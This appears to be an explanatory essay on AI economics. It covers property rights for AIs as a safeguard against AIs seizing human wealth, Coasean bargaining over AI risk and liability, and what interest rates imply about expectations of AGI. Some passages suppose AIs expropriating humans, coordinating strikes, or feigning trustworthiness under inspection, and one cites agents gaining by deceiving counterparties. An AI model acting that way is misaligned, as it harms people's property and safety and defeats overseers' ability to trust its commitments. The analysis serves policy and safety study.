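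Assadi supports this with the example of "war communism" in Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. In episode 48 of AXRP, an interview with the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy does not explain the whole decline. The Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work the country needed.

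Filan's main objection starts from this difference. Property rights are useful because they encourage productive people to work, invest and cooperate. If people produced nothing, AIs could take their property without discouraging any useful work. The AIs could limit the seizures to those who contribute nothing, so every AI that works would still expect to keep its own property.

Assadi answered that AIs will become obsolete too. Suppose a group of older AIs still does useful work but expects better models to replace it in ten years. These AIs will want to keep their savings after they are replaced. If they help establish a rule that anyone who stops being useful loses everything, they will eventually lose everything too. They might even go on strike to prevent such a rule. If the best AIs did 60 percent of all work and weaker ones did the other 40 percent, a strike by the weaker ones could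 cost the best AIs more than human property was worth.

Filan pointed out that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, whereas conquerors of Alaska could not replace Alaskans so easily. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be better for simple tasks, so the winners would have to build more of them anyway. Filan thought valuable computers might become very hard to destroy, and both agreed that this was an open question.

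People do not seem to follow this logic in how they treat animals. Filan suggested that if the fear of setting a bad example were strong, people who expect superintelligence would stop killing pigs, in case AI later treated people the same way. He believed that vegetarianism was more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but that most of them still ate meat. Assadi answered that animals do not respect any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them, whereas AIs would know that more capable AIs were coming.

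The fear of being next also depends on which rule the AIs think they are setting. An AI that expects to become obsolete has reason to worry if the rule is that useless owners lose their property, but not if the rule is that only AIs may own property, because it would still be an AI.

Assadi finds this possibility unlikely. Most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and he expects conflicts between mixed coalitions of people and AIs, or between groups of AIs. He also argues that denying rights to all AIs would make the division between AIs and people more prominent and give the AIs a shared reason to revolt, as slaves have done.

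The history of the Cherokees suggests that a government can take one group's property while still protecting another's. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a similar system of government. In the 1830s the government took their land anyway and forced them to move west. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and he argues that the decision hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting its promises. But white farmers had little reason to fear that they would lose their land too, and the law continued to protect their property. Even if taking the Cherokees' land was irrational, that did not stop the government from doing it.

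Assadi's clearest example of a total seizure that benefited the stronger side is the British colonization of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many technologies, though researchers dispute how many. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no central authority to negotiate with. Colonists killed many Tasmanians in small clashes and sent the remaining few to a penal settlement, where most of them died. Some descendants of the Tasmanians survive today.

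Assadi sees two important differences between the Tasmanian case and AI. The technological gap between the British and the Tasmanians was already enormous when they met, and they had never shared a system of property. AIs would start out close to human abilities and would spend years earning, buying and investing under human law. Even if the gap later grew as large as it was in Tasmania, the AIs would depend on a legal system that also protected people. Assadi compares this to Amazon, which is vastly more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach but does not take his cart.

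However, a government stronger than both Amazon and the ice cream seller would punish such a theft. If AIs became stronger than every government, protection would have to come from other AIs. Assadi expects they might police each other, but the comparison with Amazon cannot show that they would.

A few exceptions could also be enough to destroy the system. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of trying to seize property, even if this was not quite rational. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would try is 39 percent, and with 500 it is 92 percent. Once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back.

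For Assadi's argument to work, several things have to be true:

- There are many AIs of unequal ability, and none can manage without the others.
- AIs expect continued progress, or something else that could leave them unable to earn a living.
- AIs do not set up a separate property system that excludes people.
- AIs plan ahead and have no particular hatred of people.

A single AI that quickly surpassed everyone else would not meet the first condition, and Assadi accepts that property rights would then do little good. He thinks there is a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI improving its own software will lead to an explosion of progress. Even with property rights for AI, he puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, and he thinks it might be twice as high without them. These are personal estimates, and someone who expects faster progress would give more weight to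 the cases where the argument fails.

Companies may also see little reason to build AI that can keep its own wages. Filan suggested that the proposal might be a way of pausing AI development without saying so. Assadi replied that companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings willingly, which would reward companies for making AI that shares their goals. Filan thought that if companies could do this reliably, they could make AI safe without giving it property. Assadi agreed that they could if the training worked forever, but he expected the values of later AIs to drift. He also suggested a compromise: the developer would own a share of each AI's income.

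In the comments on the LessWrong post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in something. Assadi expects AIs to control most property eventually, with or without such rights, because they will earn and invest more.

Suppose people start with 99 percent of all wealth and AIs with the rest, and people's wealth grows by 5 percent a year while the AIs' grows by 15 percent. After a century, people are more than 130 times as rich but own only about 1 percent of all wealth. AIs would then have little to gain by robbing them, but people would also have few resources, compared with the AIs, to defend their property.

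## The Coase theorem: bargaining over harm from AI

Even when people can't seize each other's property, they can harm each other by how they use their own. A factory's smoke can ruin a laundry's clean sheets, and a company that releases dangerous AI can put millions of people at risk. Governments usually respond to such harms with taxes or rules. People who distrust that response often cite the Coase theorem, which suggests that the parties could settle the matter by bargaining.

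### Who pays for the filter

Suppose the smoke does $100 of damage a year to the laundry, and a filter that would stop it costs $60 a year. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory must pay either $100 in damages or $60 for the filter, so it installs the filter. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry can offer it $80 a year to install the filter. The factory then makes $20, and the laundry pays $80 to avoid $100 of damage. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the only difference is who pays. If the filter cost $150, the smoke would continue in both cases.

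In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase describes a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year, and three destroy $6. If the rancher is liable for the damage, a third steer costs him another $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without the third steer, so the rancher gives up $3 by keeping it. The third steer costs him the same either way, so he makes the same decision about whether to keep it.

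The argument contains two claims, which Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, calls the efficiency claim and the invariance claim. The efficiency claim is that the parties will reach an efficient outcome. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same outcome whoever holds the right at first. Medema shows that invariance needs stronger assumptions than efficiency does.

George Stigler named the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Coase himself had not presented the result as a theorem, and as Medema points out, it takes up only 14 of his article's 44 pages. Coase used it to show that a world of costless bargaining would not need pollution taxes. He then turned to the real world, where transaction costs are often high. He argued that markets, firms, governments and inaction all have costs there, so people must compare them case by case. He thought regulation was especially likely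 to help when smoke affects many people. The theorem therefore can't settle whether governments should regulate AI, and Coase would not have used it that way.

The filter example depends on five premises:

- Defined rights: the law settles whether the factory may emit smoke.
- Enforceable deals: a factory that takes the $80 has to install the filter.
- Cheap bargaining: if lawyers cost more than $40, the most the two sides can gain, there is no point in making a deal.
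- Known values: each side knows what the smoke and the filter cost the other.
- Ability to pay: the laundry has at least $60 to offer.

### When each side has a secret

In practice, perhaps only the factory knows what its filter would cost, and only the laundry knows how much the smoke hurts its business. Both then have a reason to exaggerate, which can prevent a deal.

Suppose the factory has the right to emit smoke, so it is in effect selling clean air to the laundry. The cost of the filter and the value of clean air to the laundry are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Each side names a price. If the laundry's offer is at least as high as the factory's demand, the laundry pays the price halfway between them. Otherwise there is no deal.

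If the filter costs the factory $40 and clean air is worth $60 to the laundry, a price of $50 would leave each side $10 better off. But in the equilibrium of this game, the factory demands $51.67 and the laundry offers $48.33, so the smoke continues. Exaggerating is rational for each side because it improves the price that side gets whenever a deal goes through.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when the two sides' ranges of possible values overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal if either side may walk away and no outsider adds money. A laundry that values clean air at $60 can pretend to value it at $50, and the factory can misstate its value too. To make honesty worthwhile, the rules must let each side gain at least as much by telling the truth as by pretending. In this example, if every worthwhile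 deal is to go through, each side needs an average gain of $16.67, or $33.33 together. But the deals create an average gain of only $16.67, so an outsider would have to supply the other half.

In this example, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when clean air is worth at least $25 more than the filter costs. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only about 16 percent of the total gain.

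The result does not apply if everyone already knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the damage is certainly above $90 and the filter certainly costs less than $70, a fixed price of $80 always works. But where there is doubt, private information biases even the best attainable outcome toward whoever holds the right, as Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page showed in later work that Medema describes. There is too much pollution when polluters hold the right and too little when their victims do. Similarly, if developers have a right to release AI and people must pay them for safety, bargaining under private information would leave too much risk.

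### Why the first owner of a right can matter

The invariance claim can fail even if nobody has private information. Suppose a woman who lives beside the factory would demand $200 a year to put up with the smoke, but can afford only $40 a year to stop it. A filter costs $60 a year. If she has a right to clean air, the factory installs the filter, because that is cheaper than paying her $200. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, she can't afford the filter, and the smoke continues. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, but the amount of smoke depends on who holds the right.

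What people will pay for something can differ from what they would accept to give it up, because they may lack money, have no good substitute, or value a thing more once they own it. Medema reports that Coase thought income effects would normally be small enough to ignore. That is plausible for a steer or a filter, but not when the harm is a risk of death. Someone with $500 can pay at most $500 to avoid the risk, but might demand far more to accept it.

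### AI agents as negotiators

AI could make bargaining far cheaper by doing work that now takes people's time. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of a 2026 volume on transformative AI, examines AI agents that search, negotiate and sign contracts for their users. Such agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. For example, an agent could negotiate with many landlords at once and start a year and a half before its user needs the house. The argument assumes that many transaction costs are labor costs, as Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) state in workshop slides on the chapter.

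The chapter also describes how cheap agents could make markets work worse. If 100 job seekers each send 200 applications instead of five, employers must sort through 20,000 applications instead of 500 for the same number of jobs. Applying also used to take effort, which showed that an applicant was serious. Websites face a similar flood of visits from agents, and Cloudflare, which manages internet traffic, now lets websites charge agents for access. Sellers may respond to clever shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it mostly did not.

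Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on welfare is an empirical question. They leave superintelligence out of their analysis, so their argument does not cover AI that could outwit everyone else in the market. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has an interest in how such agents shop, though the chapter states that its views are not Amazon's.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier applies the idea to politics. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a loyal personal agent that knows what they want. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent asks passing diesel trucks for a "clean air fee." A truck that would save $3 by using the street pays a $2 fee but takes another route if the fee is $5. When a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the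 price to zero. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition to bargain with a factory.

Krier recognizes that some residents may hold out for an absurd price. He proposes a voluntary club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept for, say, letting a developer build an ugly block of flats. Software then turns these figures into a single offer. He thinks homeowners would do best to enter their true figure because everyone would receive the same clearing price, whatever they had entered.

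This works less well than he suggests. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the project is worth $120,000 to the developer. The homeowners need only $90,000 in total, so the project should go ahead. But a common price that satisfies all three must be at least $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total, so the deal fails. If the club instead pays people according to the figures they enter, they have a reason to exaggerate, which is Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem with more people involved.

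Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they name. At 2 percent a year, someone who claims that a view is worth $10 million would owe $200,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalize people who really value their homes far more than anyone else does. Because no one would volunteer for such a tax, a government would have to impose it.

### Unequal agents and corrupt enforcers

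One reader of Krier's essay worried that people with better agents could cheat the payment system and then bribe whoever enforces the rules. Agents might also differ from each other much more than people do. Krier partly addresses these concerns in the essay. He expects agents to become as cheap and uniform as phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he suggests that governments could give everyone a basic agent. The comparison with phones may fail if agents bargain better with more compute, because rich people can afford more of it.

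Current models already differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had AI agents run an online business and haggle with simulated suppliers. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first price scores 0.50, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.81 and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.60. In a purchase with $1,000 of room to bargain, the best model would save its owner about $215 more than the worst. The choice of model affected the result about four times as much as the type of supplier did.

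Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, although the agents also abandoned about 11 percent of the negotiations they began. This is good evidence that AI can bargain with low transaction costs. It is weaker evidence about bargaining between two capable agents that each have private information, because each supplier followed one of six preset patterns of behavior.

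In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), letting buyer agents use deception raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by about 11 percentage points and improved the buyers' average results. If deception improves results, competition between companies that sell agents may not make the agents honest toward the other side, even if each agent is perfectly loyal to its user. Every model also did worse as a buyer when it faced a monopoly, so bargaining skill did not make up for having no other seller.

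### Which costs of bargaining AI would lower

| Cost | Likely effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the other parties | Much lower | An agent can contact thousands of people at once |
| Negotiating and drafting | Much lower | Compute replaces the time of lawyers and brokers |
| Checking that people keep a deal | Lower for anything that sensors or records can capture | A truck's route is easy to log, but an AI's intentions are not |
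| Verifying identities | Could rise or fall | AI can check documents, but one person can run thousands of fake customers |
| Strategic secrecy | Mostly unchanged | Agents have the same reasons to bluff as their users |
| Holdouts and free riders | Mostly unchanged | A loyal agent holds out whenever that helps its user |
| Commitment | Mostly unchanged | A promise still needs someone strong enough to enforce it |

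AI could reduce secrecy in some cases. If a factory's agent can prove from invoices that the filter costs $95, it will do so, and the neighbors can then suspect any factory that offers no proof of having a cheap filter. But an agent can't use invoices to prove how much someone enjoys a quiet evening.

Low bargaining costs can make some agreements less stable. Medema describes an example by Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen in which two factories, A and B, pollute a third firm, C, and have the right to do so. All three together can earn $40,000. As pairs, A and B could earn $15,000, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so keeping every pair from leaving would take at least half the sum of those figures, or $41,000. The three firms have only $40,000, so some pair can always do better by breaking away. If renegotiating costs nothing, they could go on switching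 partners forever. Contracts with penalties can prevent this. The problem may also be uncommon, since Alex Robson calculated that bargaining succeeds in five cases out of six if all possible payoffs are equally likely.

The phrase "transaction costs" has a broad and a narrow meaning, and confusing them makes it easy to claim too much. Economists who defend the theorem often count every obstacle to a deal as a transaction cost, including secrets and broken promises, which makes the theorem nearly true by definition. But people who predict that AI will eliminate transaction costs usually mean the costs of finding someone to deal with, negotiating and writing the contract. If those fell to zero and the other obstacles remained, the theorem would still not apply.

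### Bargaining over a catastrophe

Krier accepts that his system can't price catastrophic risks. A terrorist who wants to release a pathogen does not want to bargain, and Krier thinks the state has to forbid such acts. A company that develops AI is a harder case, because it wants to make money and would respond to a price.

Suppose a developer's new system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected damage is $100 billion. A safety measure that costs $20 billion would halve the risk, preventing $50 billion of expected damage, so it is worth buying.

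If the developer has the right to release the system as it is, the world's eight billion people could pay for the safety measure at $2.50 each, and each would avoid $6.25 of expected damage on average. Personal agents could collect the money at almost no cost. But a person who pays nothing is just as safe as one who pays, and a single $2.50 makes practically no difference to the total. An agent loyal to its user would therefore advise her to let others pay. A contract that collects money only if enough people sign would prevent her from paying for nothing, but she would still do better if the others signed without her. Paying developers for safety would also reward recklessness, since a company could start a dangerous project in order to collect money for making it safer.

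If everyone instead has a right not to face the risk, the developer needs consent from all eight billion people. If one person in a million refuses, there are 8,000 vetoes. A majority vote would avoid the deadlock, but the outvoted would bear a risk they never agreed to, and the decision would be political rather than a voluntary exchange.

People who are not yet born can't take part in the bargaining, though a catastrophe could harm them or prevent them from living. Medema reports a defense of the theorem that says fully specified rights would guarantee compensation, which would protect future generations too. But someone alive today would have to hold those rights for them and decide what price to ask, and no future person could fire a trustee who asked too little.

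Letting the developer go ahead but making it pay for any damage might be simpler than bargaining with billions of people. This works for the factory and the laundry, but the developer can't pay more than it has. If its assets are worth $200 billion and the damage is $100 trillion, it can pay for only a five-hundredth of the damage.

| | Everyone together | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the catastrophe | $100 billion | $200 million |
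| Expected saving from halving the risk | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of the safety measure | $20 billion | $20 billion |

A developer that cares only about profit will not spend $20 billion on a measure that saves it $100 million. The measure would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $40 trillion to lose. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but insurers have limited funds too. If the developer had $1 trillion of cover and its premiums reflected the risk exactly, halving the risk would save it only $500 million. Nobody could sue the developer if the catastrophe killed everyone.

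Liability can still work well for smaller accidents. If the worst case were $50 billion of damage, the developer could pay in full and would have the right incentive to prevent it. Managers may also care about their reputations and their own lives, so developers may be more careful than the calculation implies. But a legal system that relies on lawsuits alone is weakest at deterring the most damaging accidents.

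A government could instead charge the developer for the risk in advance. A fee of $100 billion, with half off for the safety measure, would make the measure worth buying. But the fee depends on the estimated probability of catastrophe. If the regulator put it at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $1 billion, and the discount would be too small to justify buying the measure. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the probability, so the developer and its critics would argue over it. The government could also require the measure. Coase thought this kind of solution might work best when a harm affects many people.

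### Power that nobody can buy with promises

Governments can fail too, and some economists have asked whether political bargaining could correct their failures. According to the "political Coase theorem", the victims of a wasteful policy should be able to pay the people in power to change it. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that the theorem generally fails because nobody outside the state can enforce a contract with the state.

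Suppose a dictator takes $30 million a year from an economy that produces $100 million. If he gave up power, people would invest more and the economy would produce $150 million. They could pay him a pension of $40 million a year and keep $110 million, so everyone would gain. But once he had stepped down, they would have no reason to keep paying. If he instead stayed in power and promised to take only $40 million, he could break that promise as soon as they had invested. Each side expects the other to cheat, so the dictator stays, people don't invest, and the economy remains poor. Negotiating faster would not help, because both sides already know what deal they want.

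This is the same commitment problem that can cause wars. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that groups generally reached better outcomes when their members had more ways to make binding commitments. This held even if only some players could make them, and even if doing so required a shift in political power. The experiment supports the logic of Acemoglu's argument, although its participants could rely on the experimenter to enforce the rules.

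Krier acknowledges the problem and proposes automated audits and public records of what agents negotiate, which would make it harder for officials to take bribes or seize property unnoticed. These measures would help where voters or courts can punish the abuses they reveal, but a ruler who no longer fears either could ignore the records.

AI developers may make promises of this kind. A company might offer to share its profits with everyone once it has built AGI, in return for permission to build it. Such a contract can be enforced as long as courts can seize the company's bank accounts. If AGI made the company more powerful than the government, no one could enforce the contract, just as no one can enforce the dictator's promise. A government that controlled AGI could break its promises to citizens just as easily.

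People who want such a deal to hold should therefore get as much as possible before the balance of power changes. A company could hand over shares now, or let several independent bodies control its data centers to keep it from becoming strong enough to ignore the agreement. Shares alone offer limited protection because they too depend on courts. Releasing AI in small steps would also help if each step left the government able to stop the next one.

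Deals between humans and AI systems have the same weakness, because either side could later break its promise. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs make contracts works only while the courts are stronger than the AIs, and a later legislature could take those contract rights away. An AI might be able to make a commitment that no dictator can, if others could inspect its workings and confirm that it would keep its word even after nobody could force it to. Researchers cannot yet confirm this reliably, and an AI that planned to break its promise would have a strong reason to appear trustworthy during the inspection.

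## Efficient markets: what interest rates and share prices say about AI

A government that charges AI developers for the risk of catastrophe has to estimate that risk, but experts disagree widely about it. Some economists look for an estimate in financial markets, where people lose money if they misjudge the future. They argue that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy or wipe out humanity.

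This inference relies on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information, so nobody can expect to earn unusual profits by trading on it. The hypothesis has three forms, which differ in what information they count as available. The weak form covers only past prices. The semi-strong form covers all public information, such as company accounts and published AI research. The strong form also covers private information, such as test results for an unreleased model. The arguments for expecting AGI are public, so the semi-strong form is enough here.

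Eugene Fama, who set out the three forms in 1970, also explained why nobody can test the hypothesis by itself. Suppose a pricing model implies that a share should return 8 percent a year, given its risk, but it returns 12 percent for decades. Either investors underpriced the share or the model understated its risk. Every test of market efficiency is therefore also a test of a model of what prices should be, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem. If interest rates are low, investors may have good reason not to expect transformative AI, but the market may also be wrong, or AGI might not raise interest rates.

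Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information if information costs something to collect. Suppose a fund spends $1 million a year researching a company. If the share price already reflected everything the research could reveal, the fund would lose that money. Every fund would then stop doing research, and the price would no longer reflect the information. Prices must therefore stay wrong enough for informed investors to earn back their costs. Anyone can read the arguments about AGI for free, but judging them takes skill, and an investor who judges them correctly may wait many years to profit.

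### Why the prospect of AGI might raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that transformative AI would raise real interest rates whether it went well or badly. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be very rich next year, when an extra dollar would matter little to them, or if they expect to be dead and unable to use it. This leaves fewer lenders and more borrowers, which raises the real interest rate.

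An approximate rule gives the size of the effect:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer to have things sooner), *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The curvature, *θ*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, which the table uses, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

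| | Impatience | Extinction risk | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0 | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 1% | 10% | 2% | 13% |

In the last row, a lender has a 90 percent chance of being alive to collect, so the loan has to pay about 11 percent for the lender to break even on average. The total is closer to 14.5 percent, slightly more than the sum of the separate terms.

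Interest rates rise if investors expect either growth or extinction, so we could not tell from a high rate which one they expected. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the two extremes "bliss" and "doom" and show that they affect bond prices in the same way, because an extra dollar is worthless in both.

Chow and colleagues also calculated what the 30-year real rate should be under various forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. They assumed that its arrival would bring a 15 percent chance of extinction and an 85 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth.

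| Chance of transformative AI, as seen at the start of 2023 | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45 percent by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never gone above 5 percent. They concluded that investors as a whole were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years, and did not seem to consider it especially likely within 30 to 50 years.

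The conclusion about ten years follows from the model, but the one about 30 to 50 years is much weaker. Without AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8 percent, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate. That error is as large as the effect of a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. The level of rates in 2022 could therefore count against a high probability, but it could not rule out a moderate one.

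### Do interest rates follow growth?

The rule is standard economic theory, but earlier studies had found at most a modest link between interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues thought those studies had measured real rates badly because the researchers had to guess what inflation people expected. They turned their post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which uses two better measures. One is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The other is the yield on ordinary bonds minus the inflation that professional forecasters expected in surveys covering 89 countries.

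An extra percentage point of expected GDP growth over the next ten years went with a real rate 0.60 points higher when measured with inflation-linked bonds, but only 0.19 points higher with ordinary bonds. The paper also compares changes in expected growth with changes in real rates, which gives an average of about 0.53 points.

These results support the direction of the rule, but they also show that much else affects interest rates. Differences in expected growth account for 21 to 27 percent of the variation in the yields of inflation-linked bonds, about 1 percent in the larger sample, and no more than 10 percent of the variation in changes. If the relationships held for a jump from 2 to 30 percent growth, real rates would rise by 17 points using the first figure and 5 using the second. Investors would notice either rise, but both estimates go far beyond the data, in which no country expected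 growth close to 30 percent.

No comparable evidence exists on extinction. The best substitute is studies of people who learn something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they cannot show how much interest rates would rise if everyone faced the same risk.

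### Who would make the bet?

Even if the rule is right, prices will reflect the prospect of AGI only if people who expect it act on that belief. The first of two ways Chow and colleagues proposed to do so is to bet that interest rates will rise. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value, and long-term bonds lose the most. If long-term real rates rose by 3 percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60 percent of its value, and someone who had bet $1 million against it would gain about $600,000. They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. Professional investors would probably not overlook an opportunity that large.

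Critics have replied that such a bet only ties up capital. Suppose an investor is sure that AGI will arrive in 2035 and will leave her either dead or too rich to care about her winnings. She benefits from the bet only if interest rates rise early enough for her to spend the money. That depends on when other people change their minds, which she may have no way to predict. She could try to sell her position to another believer in 2034, but that person would have even less time to enjoy the gains. She might instead spend more now, on vacations for example, but one person's spending is too small to move world interest rates. Rates would change only once millions of ordinary savers came to expect AGI, so they would reflect the beliefs of households with savings more than the forecasts of experts.

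Chow and colleagues considered a similar objection in their post. They thought it required believing that AI would destroy humanity almost overnight and that investors would not see this coming. If there are years of warning, early investors can collect their profits before the disaster. A milder version of AGI would also leave people some use for money.

In the interest-rate argument, people stop saving because they expect money to matter much less after AGI. But a bet that pays off late is attractive only if money still matters then. If investors expect money to keep much of its value, they have good reason both to bet and to keep saving, so interest rates should rise by less. To bet, they must also expect courts and exchanges to keep enforcing contracts after AGI.

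The second proposal, borrowing, avoids the timing problem. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying out next year and can borrow $10 at no interest. On average she expects to repay only $5, so she gains by borrowing even if no one else ever changes their mind. She should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100 percent.

The logic is sound, but few people can borrow at the same rate as a government. If a bank charges a believer 7 percent after inflation, borrowing to spend more today makes sense only if her own version of the rule gives a rate above 7 percent. With ordinary growth and a curvature of 1, she must put the risk of extinction above 4 percent a year. Banks also limit how much people can borrow without collateral. If a few thousand believers each borrowed $100,000, they would add a few hundred million dollars to the demand for loans, while private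 investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt at the time of the post.

One commenter under the post doubted that traders had thought about the probability of transformative AI at all. The commenter argued that prices combine what traders think, so they contain no information about questions that traders ignore. Others answered that traders should rarely ignore an important probability, because doing so means giving up profit. Another commenter noted that Jane Street, a trading firm with many employees who read about AI risk, does not bet its own money on interest rates when the bets could take years to pay off.

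Markets have sometimes been well informed. Chow and colleagues mention that shares in lithium producers rose 461 percent after the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. The pandemic is a more disputed case. US share prices did not begin to crash until February 20, 2020, weeks after some people on the forum had started stocking up on supplies. A commenter pointed out that the crash coincided almost exactly with the first clear evidence that the virus was spreading in several countries outside China.

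In both cases, traders who were right could profit within weeks or months. Neither case shows that markets can forecast an event decades away, and Chow and colleagues list tests of long-range forecasts as future research.

### A catastrophe that pays nobody

Extinction is especially hard for markets to price. An insurance policy that paid $1 million if humanity died out would be worth nothing whether the risk was 1 percent or 50 percent, because nobody would be left to collect. Hurricane insurance, by contrast, becomes more expensive when forecasters predict a worse season, because people will want the money after the storm.

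Interest rates could still reflect the risk indirectly, because people who fear it may save less, which pushes real rates up. But fear of a smaller disaster, one that most people would survive in poverty, may push real rates down, because money would be more valuable afterward and investors would save more. If investors feared both outcomes, interest rates could look ordinary.

The same problem arises when pessimists cite a falling stock market as a sign that investors fear AI, or when optimists cite a calm one as a sign that they don't. Shares become worthless if everyone dies, but so does everything else an investor could buy. Expecting extinction may therefore give her a reason to spend her savings, but it gives her no reason to hold them in cash rather than shares.

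### When AGI could lower interest rates

The approximate rule leaves out uncertainty. Suppose a worker thinks AI will either triple her income next year or halve it, with equal probability. On average her income will grow by 75 percent, so the rule gives an interest rate of 76 percent. But an extra dollar will be worth only a third as much to her if her income triples, and twice as much if it halves. On average it will be worth 17 percent more to her than it is today, so she wants to save, and would accept a safe investment that lost 13 percent of its value in a year.

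If many people fear losing their wages to AI, the prospect of AGI might lower interest rates even if everyone expects the economy to boom. In 2023, Chow and colleagues replied that unequal gains would weaken the upward pressure on rates but not remove it, because rich investors have the most influence on asset prices and would want to spend more. They also doubted that the economy could grow 30 percent a year without benefiting nearly everyone. That doubt is hard to reconcile with models like Restrepo's, in which labor's share of income approaches zero.

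Caleb Maresca's economic model tests the first reply. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his results: growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the mechanism, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. If the people who set the price of safe bonds don't share in those gains, or their wages become less valuable, they have more reason to save.

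A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had published a model in which households compete for wealth before AGI arrives, and this raises interest rates well before any breakthrough. AGI greatly changes the economy in both models, but interest rates move in different directions.

New products could also weaken the link. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth is "not really one thing." An extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer if growth only brings more of the same food and clothing. But someone who expects AI to produce a drug that adds 50 healthy years to people's lives, and expects to buy it in 2045, has a strong reason to save now. Chow and colleagues' paper accepts that steady invention of new goods could keep money valuable however rich people become. It adds that people who care only about how they compare with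 others would have no reason to save less if everyone became richer together. Neither exception applies to extinction, and expecting it would still raise rates.

### Why rates have risen since 2020

The natural rate of interest is the short-term real rate that would remain after temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of it for the United States fell for decades but have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years would produce a rise of roughly this size.

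But the rise has several rival explanations. The US government has borrowed heavily, and a larger supply of its bonds can raise the interest it has to pay. One earlier estimate is that each extra percentage point in the projected deficit-to-GDP ratio raises long-term real rates by about a quarter of a point. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* (2026) predicts high real rates because of government borrowing and declining trust in economic policy, despite also predicting slower growth. AI could raise rates without anyone expecting AGI, because companies need to borrow to build data centers.

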